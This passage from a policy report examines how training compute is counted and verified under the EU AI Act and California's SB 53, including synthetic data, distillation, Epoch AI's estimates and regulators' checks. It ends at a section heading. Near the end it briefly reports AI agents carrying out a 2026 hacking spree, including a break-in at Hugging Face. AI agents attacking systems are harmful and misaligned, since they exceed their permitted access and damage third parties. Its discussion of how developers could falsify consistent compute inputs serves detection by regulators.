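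*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, also objected to the rule and asked the Commission to drop it. It argued that developers rarely use all of a synthetic dataset in the final training data, and that they cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep.

The final guidelines avoid this difficulty by counting the discarded data too. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. It has to log everything it generated for the dataset, but it doesn't have to trace which samples survived. This method gives a higher total. If the samples in this example are of similar length, the developer counts ten times as much compute for generating them as it would if it counted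 only the surviving 10.

The rule also excludes failed experiments in generating data if the developer discards the results. In the example at the start, all of the 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count if the developer kept a tenth of the data, but none would count if it kept no data. There is some logic to excluding discarded data, since it cannot have improved the model except through what the engineers learned. But the decision to keep a small part of a dataset can determine whether the model is above the threshold.

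The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. DeepSeek's experience supports this reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3's pre-training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. No one could have worked out how much compute had gone into those answers. The exception means that two developers can train on identical text and report different totals, if one downloaded it and the other generated it privately. Read literally, it also covers a dataset that the developer generated and published itself, although that developer would know exactly what was synthetic.

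*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI and contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, estimates that generating synthetic data for the phi-4 model took about 25% of its pre-training compute budget, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The article also describes work that is harder to classify. The developer of Kimi K2 used models to generate practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and other developers use models to filter data or rate its quality. Under the Commission's general rule this work should count because it improves the model, but a developer that searched its records only for "synthetic data" could easily miss it.

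### Teacher models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Computation is used to train the teacher, to run it to produce the outputs, and to train the student. The guidelines exclude the computation used to train the teacher but not that used to run it, which appears to count under the general rule.

Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. Suppose a student with 20 billion active parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × (20 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher has 500 billion active parameters and processes the same tokens once, at two operations per parameter per token, it uses 10^25 FLOP. Including the teacher's compute raises the student's total to 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times the figure for the student's training alone.

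Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's computation if it produces soft labels, the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. They would not count it if the teacher writes ordinary text, because the result is reusable synthetic data, even though the teacher performs much the same computation in both cases. The distinction is also hard to defend by their own test, because soft labels for a fixed collection of text do not depend on the student's current state, and another student could learn from them too.

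It is harder to decide whether to count the teacher's own training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. If only its own training is counted, such a student looks much less capable than it is. Erben and colleagues reply that even with complete information, nobody knows how to convert a teacher's training compute into a share of the student's ability. Counting all of it would attribute the same computation to every student of that teacher, along with the training compute of any earlier model the teacher had learned from.

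The guidelines exclude the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, just as they exclude the training of teachers. Epoch AI considers this a gap because the quality of the scores strongly affects what the model learns. It points out that a developer may generate millions of responses to build one reward model. As an exception, Erben and colleagues would count the training of both models when the two improve each other as they train.

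### Discarded branches and repeated work

A discarded branch is an experiment or training run whose parameters do not end up in the final model. All three published standards exclude discarded branches from a model's figure, for similar reasons. According to the Commission, such work helps the final model only through the lessons people learn from it. Erben and colleagues compare those lessons to the published research that every new model already draws on.

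This reasoning works well for an early test of a new design, but it is less convincing when a developer runs the same stage several times and keeps the best result. *Olmo 3 (2025)*, the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, explains that theory gives little guidance on setting up reinforcement learning, so the team had to run multiple experiments to find the best settings for a given base model. For another stage, the team tried a range of learning rates (how strongly each example changes the parameters), which took about 18 hours with 64 chips per job.

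The unsuccessful runs resemble the 90 discarded samples in the Commission's example, since the developer needed them to find the best run, but they also resemble experiments that only teach people something. The guidelines do not settle which comparison applies, so one developer could count five runs where another counts one. The Frontier Model Forum's advice is simpler to apply because it excludes every version the developer discards.

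Developers can save memory during a training run by deleting intermediate results in the forward pass and recalculating them in the backward pass. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude this recomputation, which does not make the model more capable. Recomputing the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, an increase of a third. A hardware-based estimate will include these extra operations if the utilisation figure covers every operation the chips performed.

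### Would counting the whole project work?

A whole-project rule would avoid most of these distinctions. A developer could not lower its total by calling a run an experiment, and an auditor with a project's chip-hours would not need to sort them by purpose. The rule would also respond to Erben and colleagues' warning that every definition of cumulative compute encourages developers to prefer methods it leaves out.

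A developer could apply the rule to discarded branches run on its own chips, as long as the rule specified how to divide work shared between models. If an experiment informs three later models, the developer could assign a third of its computation to each or all of it to each, and the totals would differ. The rule would be much harder to apply to teacher models. Many developers use another company's model as a teacher, as phi-4's developer did with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and cannot report a figure that the other company keeps secret.

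Existing thresholds would also have to change. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run, so a threshold chosen with those estimates in mind would cover many more models if developers began to include years of experiments. In the example, the whole-project total is more than twice the figure under Erben and colleagues' rules. A higher threshold could compensate for this on average, but the ratio between the two totals will vary between companies.

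### Work done only for safety

If safety training counts, a developer just below a threshold has an incentive to do less of it. The industry submission makes this argument about small safety modifications, which could push an existing model over the threshold. An exemption for safety training would remove this incentive.

Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training from a model's compute figure. Developers often cannot separate training that makes a model safer from training that makes it more capable, because the same examples can teach it to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests. If safety training did not count, the total would depend on how the company described its work. The fine-tuning stages that developers have documented are also small, so counting them gives few developers a real reason to skip them. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of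 fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of pre-training.

The Commission's exemption for evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) is easier to apply, because these tests leave the parameters unchanged. It covers only "purely diagnostic" work. If a developer later trains the model on its answers from a test, the computation that produced those answers has contributed to the model and should count.

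### A small stage in Tülu 405B

Some of these disagreements have little effect on the total, as with Tülu 405B, the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B. In one stage of the fine-tuning, the Allen Institute for AI collected prompts, had its own model and several others answer them, and used a capable model such as GPT-4o to grade the answers. It then paired good answers with poor ones and trained its model to favour the good ones, using a frozen copy for comparison.

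Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage used about 150 million tokens. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, and running the frozen copy takes two. The total is therefore 8 × (150 × 10^6) × (405 × 10^9), or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the base model.

Their calculation leaves out the compute used to generate and grade the answers, which they regard as reusable synthetic data. If the institute had generated ten times as many tokens as it used, all with models of the same size, generating them would have taken 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1/33,000 of the base model's compute. The Commission's rule and the JRC study's rule would then give the same figure to any sensible number of digits.

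The effect on the model was easier to detect. According to Erben and colleagues, the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. They call this marginal, but note that such methods can improve particular abilities much more. In another case they cite, fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute.

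They suggest that a regulator should therefore be able to demand a detailed account of a small training stage that worries it. The account could help the regulator understand the method, but adding 5 × 10^20 to 4 × 10^25 would give it no useful information. If a stage this small created a dangerous ability, only tests of the model would reveal it.

### What DeepSeek's figure left out

With DeepSeek-V3, the omitted work may be much larger. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer inputs took 119,000, and the remaining training took 5,000.

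DeepSeek said that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Most counting standards would also exclude this work, so the figure is fairly close to the one the Commission's guidelines would require. It is misleading only if taken as the cost of developing the model.

In the stage after pre-training, which took 5,000 hours, DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from a model in its R1 series. V3's figure does not include the training of that R1 model, and the guidelines would not require DeepSeek to include it.

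The figure for DeepSeek's R1 depends heavily on where the count begins. Guo and colleagues later reported 147,000 hours, or $294,000, for R1 itself. But R1 started from the pre-trained version of V3, and adding the 2.783 million hours for that base gives 2.93 million hours and about $5.9 million, twenty times as much. The EU and California both count the original training, so the smaller figure would not qualify as a model total under either's rules. The 147,000 hours also leave out preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on other chips.

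About 101,000 of these hours went into R1-Zero, a separate model that also started from V3's base. R1 did not use R1-Zero's parameters. Under the Commission's guidelines, DeepSeek could probably count R1-Zero's training as the training of a teacher model or as exploratory research, and report only 46,000 hours for the later stages. That would cut the post-training figure by two-thirds but the total by less than 4%.

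The published hours also make it doubtful that R1's later training took about a fifth of the compute, an estimate that both Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI use. By the simple architecture formula, V3's pre-training took 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do a fifth of that in 147,000 hours, each chip would have had to run, on average, more than three times as fast as it did in pre-training. Chips usually run more slowly when generating text, so the true share was probably at or below the 5% calculated from the hours.

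If the European threshold counted computation from the whole project, DeepSeek-V3 could still have exceeded it. Its official pre-training used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, so the excluded research would have had to use about twice as much computation as the pre-training. DeepSeek has not published enough to rule that out.

### The American definition and the growth of reinforcement learning

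The definition in California's SB 53 is shorter than any of these standards. It lists later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside the original training run, so those stages count even if they are small, as does safety training that takes the form of fine-tuning. Neither this definition nor the nearly identical ones in New York and Illinois mention synthetic data, teacher models or discarded branches.

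A developer close to the limit could therefore argue that generating synthetic data is separate from the training run, while a regulator could argue that the data was generated only for that run. The EU addresses this point in a recital and an annex, which the American definition lacks.

A model's figure can also depend on how the developer labels its work. When a model generates answers during reinforcement learning and learns from their scores, the computation belongs to a stage that the statute names. If the same model generates the same answers in advance and the developer saves the best ones for fine-tuning, the work looks like synthetic data generation, even though it may take nearly the same number of operations.

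These choices mattered little while pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, as Epoch AI says it did when the EU drafted the AI Act. By the time Epoch AI published its article, the compute used to train models to reason was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training cannot keep growing that fast, because a stage that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up within about half a year and could then grow only as fast as the company's supply of chips allowed.

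The evidence from open developers is more modest. *Buy versus Build an LLM (2026)*, a guide for governments, lists about 258,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of the Chinese model MiniMax-M1, compared with 147,000 for R1. Pre-training still took most of the chip-hours for *Olmo 3*, although the later stages took a significant share. The largest companies publish too little about how they divide computation between pre-training and later stages for outsiders to know how far the balance has shifted.

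Even a small share can have a large effect on ability. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that this improvement took less than 10% extra compute. A larger share would also affect the count. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and the same amount on reinforcement learning, with three-quarters of the reinforcement learning compute going into generating attempts. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, above the American threshold. If the developer left out the generated attempts because it had recorded them as data production or ordinary use of the model, it would report 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

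## What companies disclose and how outsiders estimate the rest

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no training-compute figures for their leading models, so the public depends on estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of three even when the evidence is good. A regulator with the power to demand the figures can do better. The European Commission has that power, but California's SB 53 gives the state no routine way to get them.

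### What each law requires

In the EU, the public and the regulator receive different documents. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, including publishing a summary of its training content and drawing up technical documentation. The provider does not have to publish the documentation, but Article 53 of the act requires it to give the documentation, on request, to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the training time and the computing resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP. Officials must keep any trade secrets in it confidential.

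This partly fills a gap in the notification procedure, because a developer just below the threshold should still have the figure on file, and the AI Office can ask to see it. But the office has to either suspect a problem first or routinely ask every provider. Providers of openly licensed models with public parameters do not have to prepare the file unless the model poses systemic risk, so an open developer that believes it is just under the threshold may have no document for the office to request.

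SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute or file it confidentially. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The incident reports and summaries of internal risks that they send to the state are exempt from California's public-records law. California could receive compute figures through the same confidential channels, but legislators would have to require developers to send them.

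### The Commission's list

Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. In late October 2026, the Commission's page on Article 52 described this duty and linked to the guidelines, but not to a list. Secondary reports describe a list from May 2026. The Commission's page does not confirm these reports, though a list could exist without being linked there.

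Readers would still learn little about training compute from a complete list, because Article 52(6) requires it to name the models but not to give their compute figures. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, so a model on the list may have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A model above that threshold could be missing because its provider had persuaded the Commission that it posed no systemic risk.

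### What companies publish

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities regularly score AI developers on 100 indicators for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69, down from 58 the year before. IBM received 95, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. The fall is somewhat hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them stricter. Companies also cooperated less, as only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

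Nine of the indicators concern compute, including the amount used, the hardware, the length of the run and the energy consumed. Wan and colleagues list training compute among the topics companies disclose least about. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025, a change that stricter scoring cannot explain.

The index has separate indicators for compute used in the final training run and compute including experiments. EU law uses a different figure, the Commission's cumulative total, which includes compute used to generate private synthetic data and excludes discarded experiments. A company could satisfy both indicators without publishing that total.

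Epoch AI's database gives a broader but less direct measure. According to *Records*, the database has a training-compute value for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%. Some of those values are Epoch's own estimates, so the share with a figure from the developer must be lower. The database also often lacks the information needed to make an estimate. It has the number of chips for 23% of models, the training time for 15%, and a measured utilisation based on useful training work for 63 models, about 2%.

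These percentages cover models going back to 1950, including academic ones, so they do not give the disclosure rate for recent leading models. For those, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. It also says that US models in recent years "have not directly reported their training compute". That is a fair description of the three companies but too broad for US models as a whole, since Meta reported a total for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

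Meta has since become less open. It released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, among companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. When Inflection AI announced its Inflection-2 model, it published a total training compute of about 10^25 FLOP.

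Outsiders can sometimes make a good estimate without a technical report. Epoch AI puts Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest of the Llama 4 models, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and rates the estimate as high-precision because Epoch knew the parameter count and the amount of training data. The figure is preliminary, since Meta was still training the model.

### Trade secrets and confidential reporting

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

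A single total reveals little by itself, but a competitor can combine it with other information. Suppose a company publishes a pre-training total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a competitor guesses from the price and speed of the service that the model has 200 billion active parameters. Dividing the total by six times the parameter count gives an estimate of 50 trillion training tokens, a figure the company may have wanted to keep secret. A breakdown by training stage would reveal more, because it would show how much the company was investing in reinforcement learning. Anyone can also compare the total with the model's test scores to judge how efficient the company is.

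Competition is a real reason for companies not to publish their training compute, but a much weaker reason not to tell a regulator. An official who knows the total does not compete with the company, and the EU already asks for the information under a duty of confidentiality. The information could still leak, but a regulator can reduce that risk by asking only for the total at first and inspecting the breakdown at the company's offices. Secrecy is easier to justify before a model is released. A European provider may have to notify the Commission during training, and publishing the information immediately could reveal a product that nobody outside the company knew about.

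Independent researchers cannot challenge a figure that is reported confidentially, but publishing the total alone would not help them much. Outsiders could check Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta had also published the inputs to both formulas. With only a total, they would have to compare it with an estimate that might itself be wrong by a factor of three or ten. Companies have the most reason to protect the details that outsiders would need to check a public figure.

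Competition explains only some of the differences between companies. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure mostly reflects how much priority a company gives it. The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle of the index, which the researchers attribute to companies wanting to avoid the bottom but having little incentive to reach the top. IBM discloses far more and has stayed in business, but it sells mainly to other companies, so its experience is weak evidence of what OpenAI would lose by giving Google the same information. Wan and colleagues do not expect the market to bring improvement on many of the topics where disclosure is weakest.

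### How Epoch makes its estimates

When a developer publishes no total, Epoch AI uses one of the two standard formulas if it can. According to *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, it prefers the architecture-based estimate because a hardware-based one usually requires a guess about utilisation. Epoch takes utilisation of 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs.

Epoch gives the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI said that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, but did not state the number format or the utilisation. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilisation, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

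For the leading closed models, Epoch often has less than that. It estimated the compute for Mistral Large from the reported training cost and a cloud company's rental price. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had comments from Anthropic that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips, and $90 million buys 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch allows for more uncertainty, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 and an estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. The whole range is above the European threshold, and its upper end reaches the American one.

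Epoch labels its database entries by confidence and attaches a 90% range to each label. The table applies those ranges to Epoch's GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Epoch's label | Possible error, up or down | Range around 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Lowest estimate whose full range is above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 7 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
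| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Epoch gives its GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative one, since it relied on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. The labels are broad, so the error in a particular case may be much smaller than the label allows. For example, Epoch labels a total that the developer has reported directly as "confident", although there is little room for error in it. Even the narrowest label allows a far larger error than the 30% that the Commission accepts from a provider.

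Epoch's estimates may also measure something different from the legal total. Its definitions cover pre-training and fine-tuning but do not mention generating synthetic data. If the compute used to generate private synthetic data takes a model over the EU threshold, Epoch could calculate the rest of the training compute correctly and still place the model below the threshold.

### Estimating compute from test scores

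If Epoch knows too little about a model's size, data or hardware, it can estimate the model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute it knows. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the undocumented model's score. The final estimate is the median across the available benchmarks.

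To test the method, Epoch removed known models from the data one at a time and estimated their compute as if it were secret. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, when the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25, and 4.6 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

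Mistakes of this kind are likely whenever a developer becomes more efficient. Better data and training methods raise a model's scores without raising its training compute, so a curve based on older models overestimates a newer model's compute. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others and the estimate would probably have been too high.

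Distillation also inflates estimates based on benchmark scores, because a curve fitted to models trained without teachers will overestimate the training compute of a high-scoring student. Reasoning models do more computation while answering a question, so two copies of the same model can get different scores, despite identical training compute, if one has more time to work on its answers. Epoch therefore does not use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for reasoning models.

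Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. If both models had used all their parameters on the same amount of text, Grok 4's pre-training would have taken almost 90 times as much computation. The real ratio may be quite different, and similar results on several benchmarks do not make the models equal in general. But someone who saw only those scores would have had little reason to suspect a large difference in training compute.

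### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5, a stronger model, in August. In September, Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had not published a total for either model, so this was an outside estimate.

A stronger model can take less compute to train than its predecessor, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the older model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it for pre-training. The developer pre-trains a smaller successor with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 4 × 10^25, a third less than the older model. The successor may still be better at mathematics and programming, because a modest amount of reinforcement learning can greatly improve those abilities, as it did with o1. Estimating compute from a benchmark curve would then wrongly rank the successor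 above the older model.

A regulator therefore cannot assume that a company's newest and best model used the most training compute, or that it exceeded a threshold because an earlier model did. A low declared figure for a strong model may be correct.

The case also raises doubts about some of Epoch AI's classifications. Epoch lists GPT-4.1 as probably above the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, partly because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and partly because OpenAI had more hardware by then. Better performance is weak evidence of more compute if GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less. The classification may still be right, since Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4.1 would have had to use less than a sixth of that to fall below the threshold. Performance can support a rough classification when the estimate is several times the threshold, but it can't settle cases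 close to the threshold.

Benchmark-based estimates of training compute should not be used to show that compute predicts performance, because they are calculated by assuming that it does. Epoch AI warns researchers to leave them out of such studies. Lawmakers reviewing a compute threshold need the same caution, or they could end up justifying it with figures inferred from benchmark scores.

### How many models are above the threshold

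Epoch AI counts 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It lists another 22 that it believes are below that threshold but cannot confidently rule out. It does not count fine-tuned versions of the same model separately.

Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. For eight models it gives no number, only a judgement that they are probably above the threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed 19 of the 33 models, and none of those has a high-precision estimate. The high-precision estimates are for models from companies such as Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and from several Chinese developers.

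Only two of the numerical estimates exceed the American threshold of 10^26, those for Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch thinks Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so its true figure could be below the threshold.

The newest models on the list date from around the middle of 2025, so 33 is an outdated minimum. Grok 4, released that July, is missing, although Epoch AI elsewhere estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch has also projected that fixed thresholds will eventually cover many models unless governments raise them.

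Epoch AI's recent publications rank the closed frontier models of 2026 by ability but don't give comparable estimates of their training compute. In September 2026, its summary of key findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. In mid-November, the ten newest entries in its *Data Insights* included scores on its index of general capability for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (166), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (162), but none covered how much compute was used to train these models.

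## How a regulator can check a declared figure

Suppose a provider tells the European Commission that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can demand the model's size and the number of chips used to train it, which outside researchers often have to guess. It can then compare the provider's two estimates, look for records that someone else made, have an auditor inspect the provider's systems, or act on a report from an employee.

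### Comparing the two estimates

The easiest check is to ask the provider to calculate the figure in two ways, from the hardware and from the architecture. Erben and colleagues suggest this in their study for the JRC, and would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the provider had not complied. But they report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two even when nobody has done anything wrong.

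Allowing for a gap between the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates is a problem near a threshold. If the first estimate is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the second is 0.95 × 10^25, the model is above the EU threshold of 10^25 by one method and below it by the other. The gap isn't evidence of misconduct, and the Commission can't tell from the comparison whether the model is covered.

Using the 8-bit peak speed for a 16-bit run would explain the whole gap between the two estimates, and the lower one would be correct. Smaller discrepancies can also add up, because they multiply together. Counting recomputation can raise the hardware-based estimate by a third, and if 10% of the run was lost time, counting it as productive raises the estimate by another 11%. If the architecture formula also leaves out attention, as the simple version did for Llama 3.1 405B, the gap reaches a factor of almost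 1.6.

The factor of two comes from research in which outsiders had to guess some of the inputs. Across 23 models with both kinds of estimate, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4, and for Llama they differed by less than a fifth. A developer with complete records should usually do better than a factor of two, so a regulator can reasonably ask it to explain a gap that large.

A regulator can use the Commission's 30% margin to justify asking a provider for estimates by two methods. Suppose one method gives 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP and the other gives 1.9 × 10^25. If the first estimate is accurate to within 30%, the true value is at most 1.24 × 10^25. If the second is equally accurate, the true value is at least 1.33 × 10^25. At least one estimate must therefore be outside the margin, as is the case whenever one is more than about 1.86 times the other. The provider may still be honest, since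 the guidelines let it use a single method. But if it has both results, it needs to find the error before it can call either one its best judgement.

Erben and colleagues would combine the two estimates by taking their harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the lower estimate. Here it gives 1.27 × 10^25, so the model would be covered. With estimates of 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10^25 and the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, so whether the model is covered would depend on which average is used. Neither average corrects a mistake in the estimates. If the developer used the wrong peak speed in the first example, the true total is 0.95 × 10^25, and averaging would wrongly put the model above the threshold.

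The factor of ten is too generous to be the only test. Suppose a company gives an honest hardware-based estimate of 4 × 10^25 and a false architecture-based one of 9 × 10^24. They differ by a factor of only 4.4, although the first is four times the threshold and the second is below it. According to the study, a conflict with other information from the company would also be evidence of non-compliance, and a regulator could ask for a detailed justification of each estimate. But the study gives no rule for gaps between a factor of two and a factor of ten, so a regulator would have to rely on follow-up questions in those cases.

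### False inputs that agree

A company can also supply false inputs that are consistent with each other. In the example below, the model took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but the company reports half the tokens and half the chip-hours.

| | Actual run | Reported run |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 5 trillion |
| H100 chip-hours | 12.6 million | 6.3 million |
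| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Architecture-based estimate (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Hardware-based estimate (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |

The reported estimates agree exactly, but both are wrong by half. The company supplied all the numbers, so comparing them shows only whether they are consistent with each other. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot detect fraudulent reporting. It also cannot detect some honest errors, such as a developer forgetting the same training stage in both calculations, because the two figures will still match.

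Comparison can still reveal careless arithmetic or a single false input. To catch the company in the table, the regulator needs evidence other than the company's submissions to it. Estimates based on test scores are too imprecise for this, since they are off by a factor of about two on average. A cloud provider's records could help if the company rented its chips.

### Energy records

A regulator can also estimate training compute from electricity use. Dividing the energy used in training by the power each chip draws gives the number of chip-hours, which the regulator can compare with the developer's figure. The evidence is strongest when it comes from an electricity supplier's meter.

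If each H100 draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the actual run in the table would use about 15 gigawatt-hours (GWh), but the reported chip-hours would account for only 7.6 GWh. If the data centre did nothing else in that period, the company would have to explain what used the other half of the electricity.

A mismatch between the declared figure and a site's energy use may have a good explanation, because a meter for the whole site also records the power used to serve customers and run experiments. A company's annual total is even less informative. If a company uses 5,000 GWh a year, a training run that used about 15 GWh would be 0.3% of the total. Erben and colleagues therefore say that this kind of check would need sufficiently detailed energy data.

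The power per chip is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 kilowatts, 15.1 GWh could correspond to between 10.8 and 15.1 million chip-hours. A regulator could then detect a false report of 6.3 million chip-hours, but not a report of 11 million when the true number was 12.6 million.

Even with a perfect power meter, a regulator could not calculate the number of operations without also knowing the chips' utilisation and the number format. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, discusses power meters that detect tampering and can be read remotely, but notes that they cannot reveal what computation the chips performed.

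The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. The Commission could divide that figure by the power each chip uses to check the reported chip-hours, but an estimate may be useless for this. If the provider calculated it by multiplying chip-hours by power, the division only returns the chip-hours it reported. The Commission would then need meter readings or invoices.

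### Demanding the documents

Besides the standard technical documentation, the Commission can ask for further documents and information under Article 91 of the act. Erben and colleagues list what a provider should have ready:

- the chips allocated to each training phase
- measured utilisation, and the utilisation expected from smaller experiments
- the method of calculation and its assumptions
- the duration of training
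- the model's architecture, including how many parameters are active

Under the proposal, a notification before training would also include the shortest and longest planned duration, a timeline and the expected rate of hardware failures. The proposal cites the infrastructure and training sections of Meta's Llama 3 paper as a good example, but notes that even these lack complete information about the training data.

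Plans are useful because engineers write them to get a model trained, usually before anyone disputes its compute. If the company in the table had planned to use 10 trillion tokens over 60 days, its final report of 5 trillion tokens would imply a run of about 30 days. If it did stop early, its chip bookings, saved copies of the model and internal messages should show that. A regulator that asks only for the final calculation cannot check for such contradictions.

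Documents are also a weak check because the company chooses what to hand over. A California dispute over safety incidents, not training compute, shows how a demand for documents can stall. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and served OpenAI with a subpoena. He sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint says that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

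No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Whoever is right, the state still lacked the answers it wanted when it went to court more than six weeks after the subpoena. A regulator seeking compute records could face similar difficulties and still be waiting for them when the developer released the model.

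### Sending in an auditor

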